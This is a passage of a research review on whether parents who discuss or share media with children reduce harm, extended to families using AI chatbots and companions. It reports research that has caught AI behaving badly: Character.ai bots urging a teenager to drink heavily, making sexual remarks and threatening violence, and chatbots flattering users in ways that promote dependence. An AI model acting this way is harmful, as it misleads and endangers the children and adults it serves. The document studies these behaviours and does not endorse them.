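EU Kids Online, a European research network, measured risk and harm separately in a survey of 25,142 children aged 9 to 16 in 25 countries. It again defined active mediation broadly, as talking about the internet, staying nearby or sitting with the child, encouraging the child to explore, and sharing online activities. Children whose parents did more of this encountered less risk and also less harm, which the researchers considered most important. They also did more online and had better skills. Children with more restrictions encountered less risk too, but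 had fewer opportunities and skills.

The European children were younger on average than the British teenagers, which may explain some of the contrast. Parents have more influence over what a nine-year-old does online than over what a 17-year-old does. Livingstone and Helsper also held bans constant when they estimated the link with co-use. Families who share and discuss media tend to ban things as well, so the bans may account for some of the benefit in the European survey.

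### What a correlation of -0.08 would mean

A correlation of -0.08 sounds like nothing at all, but it can correspond to a difference that parents would care about. Take 2,000 invented families, half of whom discuss media with their child, and suppose that 10% of all the children come to some particular harm in a year. If r is -0.08, and both discussion and harm are simple yes-or-no matters, the difference between the two groups' rates of harm follows from a short formula:

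difference = r × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

Here p is the overall rate of harm and q is the share of families who discuss media. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.5, the two square roots are 0.3 and 0.5, so the difference is -0.08 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or -4.8 percentage points. The rates are equally far from 10%, at 7.6% in families who discuss media and 12.4% in the others, or 76 children in 1,000 compared with 124.

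Suppose discussion causes the whole of this difference, which is a generous assumption. If the other 1,000 families also started to discuss media, 48 fewer of their children would come to harm, or about one for every 21 families. That would be a good result for something that costs no money, but 76 children in every 1,000 would still come to harm, so discussion would not be enough protection by itself.

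The conversion is only an illustration, because the -0.08 comes from studies of aggression, which researchers usually measure as a score rather than as present or absent. The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate of harm. If only 1% of the children came to harm, the same correlation would imply rates of about 0.2% and 1.8%. A weak correlation from research on aggression is not good evidence that discussing media with children makes a rare harm nine times less likely. For chatbots, there is no measured correlation to put into the formula.

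If half of the correlation came from something other than the discussion, discussion would account for a difference of 2.4 points instead of 4.8. If all of it came from something else, just as many children in the 1,000 quiet families would come to harm even if their parents started talking with them.

### Parents who talk differ in other ways

The same figures could arise even if discussion had no effect. Suppose that half of the 2,000 families are close, and that only closeness protects children. In close families 5% of the children come to harm, and in the others 15% do, whether or not the family discusses media. But close families are also more likely to talk about everything, including media.

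| Invented families | Number of families | Children who come to harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, discuss media | 740 | 37 | 5% |
| Close, don't discuss media | 260 | 13 | 5% |
| Less close, discuss media | 260 | 39 | 15% |
| Less close, don't discuss media | 740 | 111 | 15% |
| **All who discuss media** | **1,000** | **76** | **7.6%** |
| **All who don't** | **1,000** | **124** | **12.4%** |

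Researchers who asked only about discussion and harm would find a correlation of r = -0.08 in these families and could not distinguish them from families in which discussion does reduce harm. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

Real families differ in many such ways. Wang cites an analysis of EU Kids Online data from 16 countries in which family environment and socio-economic status accounted for 43% of the variation in children's life satisfaction. Enabling mediation, which is much the same as active mediation, accounted for 1%. Life satisfaction isn't the same as freedom from harm, but the comparison shows that a weak correlation could arise if even a small part of the family's influence were wrongly attributed to mediation.

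The child's age can distort the comparison in the same way. In Livingstone and Helsper's survey, parents mediated less as their children got older, and older teenagers encountered more risks. A simple correlation would therefore have made mediation look protective even if it had no effect. Parents who used the internet often or were skilled at it also mediated more.

Different kinds of mediation are also hard to separate. In Wang's European data, restriction and enabling mediation correlated at 0.40, and each correlated with monitoring at just over 0.5. A father who asks his son about a game has probably also limited how long he can play it and checked what he has been playing. If the son stays out of trouble, any or none of the three could be responsible.

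Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, as Livingstone and Helsper did for age and skills. Closeness is harder to measure than age, and adjusting for it could remove part of the benefit of discussion along with the confounding. For example, discussing media may bring a father and daughter closer, so that she tells him sooner when something goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues found better parent–child interaction in families with more co-use, but that interaction could be a cause of the co-use or a result of it.

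### Sometimes the trouble comes first

A mother who has never said much about her son's phone finds out that he has been sending photos to a stranger. She starts asking every day what he is doing online. If they answer a survey a month later, it will record frequent discussion and a serious incident, and their case will count as evidence that discussion goes along with harm.

Livingstone and Helsper found that teenagers were generally less likely to do something online if their parents reported banning it, but teenagers whose parents reported a ban on giving out personal information were slightly more likely to do so (r = +0.11). They suggest that parents may impose this ban, or become aware of imposing it, after they discover what the child has done. Wang also cites a study of eight European countries in which earlier experience with online risks was one predictor of how much parents mediated.

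If parents often react in this way, surveys will underestimate the benefit of talking and may even make talking look harmful. This reaction could also partly explain Collier and colleagues' +0.09 for co-viewing and the lack of any benefit in the British survey, because a frightened parent may well sit down next to the child.

Other reactions bias the figures in the opposite direction. Wang suggests that parents of thrill-seeking adolescents may mediate less after finding that mediation doesn't work. The families with the most trouble would then report little mediation, which would make it look more protective than it is.

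Children also influence how much their parents discuss media with them, because it is much easier to talk with a child who likes sharing her day than with one who hides what he does online. In *Likes, lies, and oversight* (2026), concealment was consistently correlated with involvement in cyberbullying, whereas the results for parental monitoring were more complex. Some of what surveys record as good parenting may therefore reflect the child's willingness to talk. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out, and there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly.

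### Parents and children describe different families

Surveys rely on people's reports of conversations at home, and parents and children often disagree. The ban on giving out personal information is again the clearest example. In Livingstone and Helsper's data, parents' reports of the ban correlated with more of the behaviour (+0.11), while teenagers' reports of it correlated with less (-0.18). For buying things online, the correlation was -0.01 using parents' reports and -0.32 using teenagers'. For email, where a ban is hard to overlook, the two correlations were almost the same, at -0.25 and -0.27.

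A rule may work only if the child knows about it. A father who thinks he forbade online shopping may have said something vague about being careful, which his daughter didn't take as a ban. Livingstone and Helsper conclude that whether the child recognizes a rule matters more than whether the parent believes they made one. They add that parents may overstate how much they do to look good to researchers.

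The teenagers' figures are weak for a different reason, because the same person answered both questions. A boy who likes to think of himself as sensible may report more rules and less rule-breaking than there were. This would strengthen the correlation even if no rule had changed what he did. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by asking parents about mediation and children about device use, but that brings back the problem of parents answering in ways that make them look good.

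No method short of recording families at home avoids both problems, so it helps to check who answered the questions before trusting a small correlation. In the conference paper by Tan's group, the source of the data was one of the few factors that significantly changed the results. If asked about shared use of a chatbot, a parent might count every evening spent in the same room, while a teenager might count only the time when the parent asked something.

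### Following families over time

Studies that question the same families repeatedly can at least show whether the talk came before the outcome. In *Longitudinal Associations of Perceived Media Parenting with Adolescent Mental Health* (Doty, Ma and colleagues, 2025), American children aged 10 to 14 reported in autumn 2019 how much their parents talked with them about what they did online. Children who reported more of this talk felt more confident in spring 2020 about making friends and getting on with others (a standardised coefficient of 0.36). The more confident children had better mental health in spring 2021 (0.22). Multiplying the two coefficients gives the indirect effect of the talk on mental health, about 0.08.

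However, discussion in 2019 had almost no association with online risk-taking in 2020, with a correlation of -0.02. Restriction did predict less risk-taking, with a coefficient of -0.20, but had no direct link with mental health. Chen and Shi found roughly the reverse in their meta-analysis, where discussion did better than restriction against risks. Doty and colleagues suggest that parents may need both discussion, to build the child's confidence, and restriction, to limit the risks.

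The study is too small to overturn a meta-analysis. Only 129 of the original 321 children were in the final sample, and children of less educated parents were among those more likely to drop out. The analysis did not control for how many risks the children were already taking in 2019, so those with strict parents may have been more cautious from the start. The sample was also too small to test whether children's behaviour changed what their parents did. The children's mental health in 2019 did not significantly predict their mental health in 2021, which is odd because wellbeing is normally fairly stable. The pandemic may have disrupted that stability, or the data may be too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

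A larger Swiss study is less encouraging about mental health. In *Exploring parental mediation trajectories and their associations with mental health and autonomy*, Mayen and Camerini (2025) followed 717 adolescents from about age 13 to 16, between 2018 and 2020, and grouped them by how much their parents set rules, talked with them and supervised them. Some parents did a lot of all three, some did little and some were in between. The groups did not differ significantly in mental health at the end of the study. Adolescents with in-between parents did feel less autonomous than those whose parents combined firm rules with a lot of talk, which suggests that parents can be involved without making a teenager feel less autonomous.

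Mayen and Camerini think mediation probably reflects a broader style of parenting. If so, talking about media may be more a sign of a good relationship than a cause of good outcomes. They asked about rules, discussion and supervision but not about sharing a device, so their study can't show whether sharing adds any benefit.

Comparing each family with itself over time is the most direct way to control for stable differences between families. If discussion helps, a child should do better after her parents have talked with her more than they usually do. *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Parental eHealth Literacy Mediation and Adolescents’ eHealth Literacy* (2025) used this approach in three waves of surveys. It studied the ability to find and judge health information online, which is more relevant to what a child needs when using a chatbot than aggression or substance use is.

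Adolescents with stronger skills had parents who gave them more guidance, as in ordinary surveys. But children's skills did not improve after their parents increased their guidance, and parents did not change their guidance after their children's skills improved. The differences between families were real but seemed long-standing.

Guidance may still help. Parents may have changed their habits too little between surveys for an effect to show, or the benefits may have built up years earlier. The study also measured a skill, not harm. But if harm follows the same pattern, most of the gap between 76 and 124 children in the invented example would reflect other differences between the families, and persuading parents who don't discuss media to start would prevent far fewer than 48 cases.

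## What has been observed when families use AI together?

Research on television and the internet provides only indirect evidence of what happens when a parent and child use a chatbot together. A few researchers have studied this directly, mostly with small groups of volunteers. They describe what parents notice, how children behave and who does the talking, but none measured whether shared use reduces harm.

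### Four weeks on Character.ai

The most detailed study with teenagers is *Exploring AI Companions Together* (Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2026), from the US. It asked mothers and their 13- to 15-year-olds to explore Character.ai over four weeks. Sixteen families began and 11 finished. The other five withdrew because the study took too much time, although the researchers paid $25 a week and a $40 bonus at the end. Four of the 11 mothers had never heard of AI companions, and the other seven had heard of them but never used one. Only one of the teenagers had used one.

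| Stage | What the family did | The mother's part |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Joined an hour-long video call about AI companions, their risks and the site | Joined the call |
| Guided joint sessions | Chatted with an assistant, a fictional character and a role-playing character from the researchers' lists, for at least 10 minutes each | Took part throughout |
| Family-led joint sessions | Chose two more characters, for about 10 minutes each, then filled in a worksheet of green, yellow and red flags | Took part throughout |
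| Solo use | The teenager reread the worksheet and chatted with two characters alone, for at least 10 minutes each | Checked in for about five minutes on each day of use |
| Building a character | The teenager designed a bot and chatted with it | Continued the check-ins |
| Interview | Looked back over the four weeks for about an hour | Spoke with the teenager present, then alone |

The joint sessions required only about 50 minutes of chatting in total, but the researchers prepared the families well. In the introduction, they warned that AI companions tend to agree with users whatever they say, and advised families to treat every reply as fiction. For the first week, they suggested activities such as telling a bot about a disagreement between the teenager and the parents, or convincing a character that it was a real person talking to a chatbot. The study is therefore closer to the television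 trials that trained parents than to ordinary use at home.

Before filling in the worksheet, the mothers and teenagers each wrote a short story about a 13-year-old who discovers AI companions, then compared their stories. They then sorted what they had seen on the site into good signs, warnings and reasons to stop. Families liked the playful prompts and the ideas for creative projects. After seeing wrong answers, they decided not to use the bots for homework. They also planned to leave at once if a character made sexual remarks or threats.

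Some of the problems they listed are specific to companions. Leaving in the middle of a conversation felt rude, so they planned a short exit line such as "gotta go, bye!" Bots meant to be supportive could feel hollow when someone brought them a real problem, so they planned not to rely on them when vulnerable. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how well the teenagers kept to these plans. One girl, Maya (all names are pseudonyms), ignored a rule about leaving rude bots. Her mother said Maya thought rude bots were fun to play with.

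### What mothers caught and what teenagers handled

Noah, aged 14, was chatting with a character called Death when the conversation took on sexual undertones. His mother expected him to notice, but he noticed only when it was "blatant and in his face". She was glad he had missed the undertones, but also unsettled. Noah seems to have been the only teenager who had used Character.ai before, so his experience may not have helped him much.

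Ella, also 14, thought a character was joking when it encouraged heavy drinking. Her mother pointed out that it had just told Ella to drink as much as she could, and Ella agreed that this was odd for an AI to say. These two incidents are the best direct evidence that a parent can catch something a teenager misses. The site's safeguards were inconsistent. Ella found that a Jack Sparrow character triggered content warnings when they discussed rum, while an "ex-best friend" character could threaten violence without triggering any.

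The teenagers also handled some situations well without help. When a bot asked Harper for her Instagram handle, she immediately made one up. When it mocked her taste in music, she tried to correct it and then started a new chat. Ella recognised that the "ex-best friend" was trying to provoke her, and her mother said she would not have worked that out herself. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the teenagers were often more fluent with the platform, while the mothers were better at noticing subtext. This conclusion fits participatory learning, in which parent and child learn from each other, but it rests on a handful of incidents.

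Another mother and daughter tested a bot's accuracy by choosing a character based on the musician Brandi Carlile. They were fans of hers and expected to recognise any mistakes. The character soon mentioned a stepson Carlile doesn't have and got the number of her daughters wrong. A parent could easily copy this by starting with a subject the family knows well, but it doesn't help with checking answers about a subject that neither parent nor child knows.

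These incidents can't show how often a mother would catch a problem. Gupta and colleagues did not film the sessions, and the families chose which screenshots to share. Seven of the 11 also used their own accounts, so the researchers probably saw little of their other chats. If a mother and son both missed something, it probably wouldn't appear in the results.

### Seeing how a character is made

Building a character made the bots seem less like people to several families. Lucas, aged 13, thought it was weird how quickly he could create a character. His mother said they had thrown in "a bunch of random things" and were amazed that a personality came out. Ella's mother noticed that the new bot seemed to take its whole personality from the first text she had drafted, which changed how she thought about the other chatbots' responses.

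Owen, aged 14, told his chatbot character to reply only "zzz", but it kept talking. He concluded that users can choose the character's personality but not how the underlying AI works. He also thought that people who understand the technology are less likely to become attached to it. This is plausible, but the study did not measure attachment, and few of these teenagers had any reason to be attached to a bot.

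The same activity can also make a bot more appealing. Avery was tired of "assertive and sassy" characters, so she built one she described as "someone you could talk to". Harper's mother was pleased that her daughter had created a bot that felt respectful to her. A lonely teenager who builds a bot might learn how easy it is to make up a personality, and still end up with a companion that suits her better than any ready-made one.

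Knowing how a chatbot works may not make children more careful about its answers. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children built their own chatbots and explained what made them trustworthy. Some considered a chatbot trustworthy even when they had set it up to give wrong answers, because it reliably followed its design. Middle-school students tended to trust their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified, while high-school students' trust was more conditional.

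Earlier work with families suggests why this might happen. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022) asked children and parents how much they trusted Amazon's voice assistant Alexa before, during and after an activity in which they built conversational agents. When the children talked about trust, they most often mentioned competence and predictability. A bot can be predictable and still give wrong answers, so parents who build one with their child may need to ask separately whether what it says is true.

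### Behaving differently when alone

Lucas told the researchers that he felt he could insult the bots when he was on his own. Asked directly, he confirmed that his mother's presence had made a difference. His answer shows a general weakness of joint sessions, where parents see only how their child behaves when a parent is watching. Insulting a chatbot is probably harmless, and some of the other children did it openly in front of their mothers.

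Several mothers felt reassured about solo use after the joint sessions. One said she hadn't really worried about what her son was doing alone, because the earlier weeks had given her a "preview". Owen's mother concluded there would be nothing to worry about if he wanted to use the site by himself. They may well be right about their own sons, but shared use could leave a child less protected if a parent sees the child behave well during it and then drops other safeguards.

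Sessions like these may also miss the kind of use that worries people most. Much of the joint activity was teasing bots and testing them with absurd requests, while earlier research cited in *What Parents Can See* finds that teenagers mostly use companions for role-play, socialising and emotional disclosure. The paper concludes that parents' and teenagers' accounts differ according to what parents can see. For example, parents can notice hours of late-night use, which helps explain why they bring up dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. But a teenager who confides in a companion in private may joke with it in front of a parent without revealing those conversations.

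Some of the teenagers preferred using Character.ai with others. Ethan said it was less fun alone, and Owen could imagine using it again mainly with a group of friends or family. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that companies should design companions for shared use. However, these teenagers had agreed to a family activity, and all but one were new to companions. Someone who already uses a companion for private support might prefer to use it alone.

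By the end of the study, some mothers were less afraid of companions and some teenagers were more sceptical of them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that shared use caused these reported changes. The introductory talk might have had the same effect without any joint sessions, or the teenagers might have got bored with the bots anyway. The study also didn't measure harm, and it followed the teenagers' solo use only while the check-ins continued, so it provides little evidence about whether any effects carry over to use without check-ins.

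The families were also unusual. Ten of the 11 mothers had at least a bachelor's degree, ten of the 11 households earned $100,000 or more, and most described close and trusting relationships. Harper's mother said that exploring companions together could be risky for families without open communication. During the study, Character.ai restricted open-ended chat for users under 18, so the results describe a product that teenagers can no longer officially use in the same way.

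### Reading with an AI character

With younger children, researchers have mostly studied AI as a partner for reading stories. In *A Home Study of Parent-Child Co-Reading with a Bilingual Conversational Agent*, He, Levine and colleagues (2024) gave five Latino families with children aged 4 to 6 a tablet with two e-books and an AI version of Rosita, a bilingual character from *Sesame Street*. After each page, the software asked the child a question about the story, such as why a boy wanted a gigantic piñata. It then asked a "family question", such as what kind of piñata the parent and child would each like at their own party.

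Parents made 52% of the remarks in response to the family questions, compared with 23% for the questions aimed at the child. Children averaged 4.85 conversational turns with their parents on a family question, although this varied widely, compared with 1.51 with the software on a question aimed at them. The families read together nearly eight times in the week, far more than the researchers had asked for. One parent said they would probably discuss books more in future, which would be a form of carry-over if it happened.

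The children knew 39% of the target words before the week and 55% after it. Without a comparison group, it's unclear how much the parents contributed, since hearing the same two stories several times would teach a child some words anyway. In *Rosita Reads With My Family*, Xu, He and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that the character encouraged parents to take part. But the researchers had written the character's questions in advance and tested them with children, so the parents had little to correct. The study therefore doesn't show how well parents would handle a general-purpose chatbot that makes things up.

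A larger study suggests that the AI's behaviour affects how well parents and children talk with each other. In *Social robots as conversational catalysts*, more than 70 pairs of parents and children read together with a robot at home over one to two months. Their conversations were better when the robot joined in than when it only listened, though the effect depended on how well the parents spoke English.

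*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025), a randomised trial, compared reading with a parent to reading with an AI for 67 children aged 5 to 8 who were learning English as a foreign language. Children who read with the AI understood the story better than those who read with a parent, and did about as well on vocabulary and retelling. Those who read with a parent showed more emotional engagement and talked more about the story. Some parents may have been at a disadvantage if English was a foreign language for them too. No group read with both a parent and the AI, so the trial can't show whether a parent adds anything when the AI is already asking good questions.

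### Talking toys

Some AI toys make it hard for a parent to join in. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that uses generative AI, at London children's centres. The researchers then interviewed each child with a parent. The toy sometimes mistook the parent's voice for the child's, and it did poorly in play with several people. Children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to listen.

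The toy also responded badly to feelings. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and changed the subject. A parent in the room could comfort the child and explain that the toy had misheard. The researchers recommend that parents play along, talk about what the toy says and keep it in shared family spaces. This seems sensible, but they did not compare children who played with a parent to children who played without one. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how children interact with generative AI toys.

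### Does a parent change how much a child trusts AI?

*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the effect of a parent's presence. In the study, 23 children aged 5 and 6 told stories with a red panda chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. Afterwards, the children agreed on average with 4.0 of 5 statements about the chatbot's ability to perceive things, such as by seeing or hearing, and 4.4 of 5 about its ability to know things. They gave their parents higher scores on both.

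During the stories, the children wore a cap that uses light to measure blood flow in the brain. Kim and colleagues focused on areas including one involved in thinking about other people's minds. In that area, children who believed more strongly that the chatbot could see and hear had more activity when they were alone with it (r = 0.68) but less when a parent joined in (r = -0.66). The researchers suggest that a parent may help a child make sense of the chatbot, leaving the child less to work out alone.

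The result is weaker than these large correlations suggest. The joint session always came last, so the children were also more used to the chatbot by then. The researchers also measured brain activity relative to the average of the three sessions, so higher activity in one session has to be balanced by lower activity in another. Since the child's beliefs had almost no correlation with activity in the parent-only session, a positive correlation in one chatbot session more or less guarantees a negative one in the other. The data may show a difference between the two chatbot sessions, but they don't show that a parent's presence reduced brain activity. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether the children believed what the chatbot told them.

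Their figures on conversation contrast with the Rosita study. Children took more than four times as many turns per minute with a parent alone as with the chatbot alone, and adding a parent to the chatbot session did not raise the rate. The method may explain some of this, because a researcher checked each of the chatbot's replies before it spoke, which may have slowed the exchange. The transcripts of the joint sessions also came from the chatbot's interface, so they may have missed remarks between parent and child. Still, a chatbot that treats every remark as addressed to it might well allow less conversation between parent and child than one that prompts them to talk to each other.

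In another experiment, reported in SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University gave 70 children aged six and eight a series of questions and let them put each one to either ChatGPT or a parent in another room. The children chose ChatGPT about five times out of seven for questions about other people's behaviour, such as why someone might look at you a lot without speaking, and nearly as often for factual questions. They mostly chose their parent for questions about their own lives, such as what their first word was.

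Most of these children (82%) said that AI could make mistakes. They had chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes beforehand and may simply have enjoyed the novelty. But if the result holds more widely, parents who disagree with a chatbot can't assume that their child will side with them. Telling a child that AI can be wrong may also achieve little if the child already knows this and asks it anyway. A parent might be more convincing when the answer depends on knowing the child. In the invented example of the quarrel, the father may know the friend and what happened last time, while the chatbot has only his daughter's account.

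No published experiment seems to have tested whether a parent's presence or comments change how much a child trusts an AI's answers. Some studies deliberately prevent parents from influencing the child. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, caregivers stayed in the room but had to avoid communicating with the child. This is a sensible way to find out what children think by themselves, but it can't show how a parent's comments would affect their judgment.

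Such an experiment would not be hard to run. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026) observed how 12 children aged 8 to 10 checked partly correct suggestions from an AI. The AI's style varied, and only four children used each version. A larger study could instead randomly assign children to work alone, beside a silent parent, or with a parent who asks how the AI knows. Testing every child alone a week later with new mistakes could also show whether any effect carried over.

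### How this compares with television

Of the kinds of talk that help with television, questions have the best support in the AI studies so far. In the 2013 trial with DVDs of children's stories, children scored higher when their parents asked questions than when their parents only commented, and Rosita's family questions prompted the same kind of back-and-forth. However, AI can now do some of this questioning itself. In the DVD trial, children with an on-screen questioner who couldn't respond to them scored between those two groups, whereas the AI in the randomised reading trial did at least as well as parents. A parent may therefore add less when children learn from a story with AI than with television. Parents still have a role in safety, because a chatbot that encourages a girl to drink is unlikely to question its own advice.

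Ella's mother criticised a bad suggestion from the AI, much as adults in the early experiments criticised violent programmes. The researchers in those experiments then measured how aggressively the children behaved or thought. Nobody measured whether Ella noticed the next bad suggestion sooner, so the AI study shows that a parent can make such a comment but not that it has any later effect.

The stories and worksheets resemble the experiment in which children wrote essays against imitating television violence and seem to have persuaded themselves. Writing about a fictional teenager who has trouble with an AI companion might persuade a real teenager in the same way, and this would be easy to test. None of these studies compared children using AI beside a silent parent with children using it alone, so whether a silent parent makes a chatbot seem more trustworthy is also untested.

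The older television results are also harder to apply to AI because a chatbot's replies depend on what the child types. A cartoon contains the same punches whether or not a mother is in the room, so she can comment on exactly what her son would have seen without her. With a chatbot, Lucas felt free to type things alone that he wouldn't type in front of his mother. Even if she responds perfectly to every reply she sees, the conversations in which he most needs help may never happen while she is there.

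## Which AI harms could a parent beside the child catch or prevent?

A parent can catch a harm only if it happens while they are there and they recognise it. Preventing harm when the child is alone depends on what the child carries over from earlier sessions with the parent. A wrong date in a history essay is much more likely to come up in front of a parent than a confession of loneliness at midnight. No study seems to have compared harms by whether a parent could catch or prevent them, so predictions have to combine evidence on how children use chatbots, what their parents notice and what discussion achieved with older media.

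### How a chatbot differs from a television programme

A parent can look up a film's rating or watch it before a child does, but can't check a chatbot's reply in advance because it doesn't exist until the child asks for it. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* also notes that a single chatbot offers information, creative writing and emotional support. A father who has tried one out for homework therefore knows little about what it will write when his son is upset.

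Age ratings may not keep children away from harmful AI characters. Yu, Mohi and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology excerpts from young people's real chats on Character.ai. Some participants wanted film-style ratings for AI characters, so that a 16-year-old couldn't talk to a killer from a horror film. But one also described a character that claimed to be 14 and wrote like an adult grooming a child. A rating based on the character's description would not have reflected this.

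Chatbot use is also more private than watching television. A mother cooking in the next room can hear a violent cartoon but not what her son is typing.

The meaning of a message can depend on the messages before it. "You're the only one who gets me" might be a joke early in a chat but a warning sign after three weeks. Some of the chats that Yu, Mohi and colleagues collected took up to 40 minutes to read, so a father who sits down halfway through sees only part of the conversation. Reading more may help less than he expects. In a pilot for *Understanding Parents' Desires*, four parents took three to five times as long to review whole conversations as single exchanges, but they raised largely the same concerns either way. However, the conversations were simulated, and four parents are too few for a firm conclusion.

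Unlike a television programme, a chatbot can also agree with the child. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Their 2025 preprint describes a test on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other users. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

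In one experiment, 800 adults each discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. Those who used a sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a less agreeable one. They also trusted the AI more. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

The father in the invented example supplied this missing point of view when he asked what the chatbot would have told the friend. He and his daughter could find out by typing the friend's side into a new chat, where the chatbot might well agree with the friend too. Flattery can also make a parent's job harder. Unlike a cartoon, a chatbot can respond to a parent's criticism, and if a girl asks it whether her father is right, it may agree with her that he isn't. Cheng and colleagues studied adults, so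 the effect on a 13-year-old could be larger or smaller.

### What reaches parents from outside the chat

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of what teenagers and parents report. The researchers collected more than three million posts, written between January 2023 and July 2026, from two Reddit forums for teenagers and six for parents. They used search terms and a language model to find 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions, including ChatGPT when someone used it for company or support. The teenagers' forums supplied 1,489 of these posts and the parents' forums 139. A language model then labelled the topics of each post, and the researchers checked its labels against those of human coders on a sample of 100.

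| What the post mentions | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Parent restricts access | Not coded | 39% |
| Parent supervises | Not coded | 37% |
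| Parent discusses rules or risks | Not coded | 32% |
| Parent and child use the AI together | Not coded | 3% |

Berkane and colleagues argue that the differences depend on what a parent outside the conversation can see. Some use leaves signs beyond the chat, such as tiredness in a child who was typing at two in the morning. Other use, such as sexual messages, stands out when a parent reads the log. But when a boy complains to a chatbot about a fight with his friend, he leaves no signs beyond the chat, and the log looks like any other. Parents would therefore often miss emotional support, the use teenagers mention most.

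Parents' mentions of apps fit this explanation. Parents named a specific platform in 45% of their posts, compared with 67% for teenagers. But they named PolyBuzz, a companion app, more often than teenagers did, typically after finding it on a child's phone. Parents also act on the traces by reading logs and then blocking what they find.

Berkane and colleagues think co-use can make parents familiar with AI companions but won't reveal when a child turns to one for emotional support. They say a teenager is unlikely to confide in a companion while a parent watches, so parents will learn about this use only if the child tells them.

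This argument is persuasive, although the study did not measure what any parent had seen. Some of the gap between 27% and 5% may come from parents who know that their child confides in a chatbot but dislike it, and so don't describe it as a benefit. When the researchers counted emotional support as a use rather than a benefit, the gap was much smaller, 31% compared with 19%.

The percentages also describe posts about companionship and similar uses, not teenagers in general. Only 12% of teenagers told Pew that they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Parents tend to post when they have found something alarming, which probably inflates the figure for sexual content. They have little reason to post when using a chatbot with their child goes well, so the posts may understate co-use.

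Only 139 posts came from parents, so the smaller figures are very rough. The 3% for co-use represents four posts, and sampling error alone makes a true share anywhere from about 1% to 7% plausible. The few accounts of co-use also involved young children, including one who was nearly four, so they provide almost no evidence about teenagers.

### How well parents judge what they see

For *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024), Yu, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 13 parents and seven teenagers in early 2024. Most of the parents thought their children had never used generative AI or had used only ChatGPT, while many of the teenagers had also tried character-based chatbots. Most of the parents thought AI works like a search engine, and some believed it checks facts before answering. The search engine comparison is more accurate now that many chatbots can search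 the web, but they can still misread what they find.

Many parents also found generative AI too complex to understand, and some wanted schools to teach children about the risks. A parent who feels unsure about the technology may hesitate to question a confidently worded answer, even when something about it seems wrong.

Other evidence is more favourable to parents. In the main study of *Understanding Parents' Desires*, 24 parents judged 12 simulated exchanges that looked harmless at first. In one, a child asked whether he could climb on the roof to see the stars better. Most parents noticed when a chatbot's reply did not account for what lay behind a child's question, a problem that a filter for banned words would miss. However, the researchers had chosen exchanges that worried some parents, and they asked the parents directly whether the exchanges were concerning. A distracted parent who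 isn't asked may notice less.

Yu, Mohi and colleagues found that parents tended to rate a chat as high risk if it contained even one worrying element, such as flirtation or a mention of suicide, while experts put more weight on whether the element recurred or intensified. The study can't show who was more accurate, because nobody knew which chats had led to harm. For suicide, reacting to a single mention is surely safer than waiting for a pattern, and one expert wanted any mention reported.

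A parent who sits in on a session can spot single events much more easily than patterns. The parent can notice one sexual remark, but even an expert couldn't tell from 20 minutes of watching whether a girl has come to depend on an AI companion. That requires knowing how often she uses it and what else she has stopped doing.

### When the parent trusts the chatbot too much

Research on health advice suggests that parents may be poor at spotting AI's mistakes. Lynch (2024) reports in *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information* that researchers at the University of Kansas showed 116 parents texts on subjects such as infant sleep training. The parents didn't know which texts came from health professionals and which came from ChatGPT. Often they couldn't tell the difference, and where their ratings differed significantly, they trusted ChatGPT's text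 more.

This shows that the parents couldn't use the style of a text to decide whether it needed checking. It doesn't prove that they were wrong, since a chatbot can write good advice. In *A Process Framework of Family AI Use in Early Education and Care* (2026), a study of urban Chinese parents, participants raised no concerns about the accuracy of AI's answers.

Warm chatbots can appeal to parents too. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) had 284 pairs of parents and 11- to 15-year-olds read two versions of a chat about a group project. In one version, the chatbot said things like "I've got your back". In the other, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings. Excluding people who wanted neither or weren't sure, 67% of adolescents preferred the warm version. Among parents choosing for their child, 53% preferred the warm version and 29% the more transparent one.

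A parent who trusts the chatbot could leave a child less protected than she would be alone. Suppose a chatbot makes ten mistakes during a month of homework, and a girl working alone would question three of them. If she stays just as alert with her father beside her, and he spots half of the mistakes she misses, they will catch 6.5 on average. But if she stops checking because he is there, and he spots only one in ten, they will catch one. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether children check less when a parent is beside them.

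The father can avoid the worse outcome without being an expert. If he doesn't know whether an answer is right, he can say so and look it up with his daughter, so that she sees him check the answer instead of approving it.

### False answers

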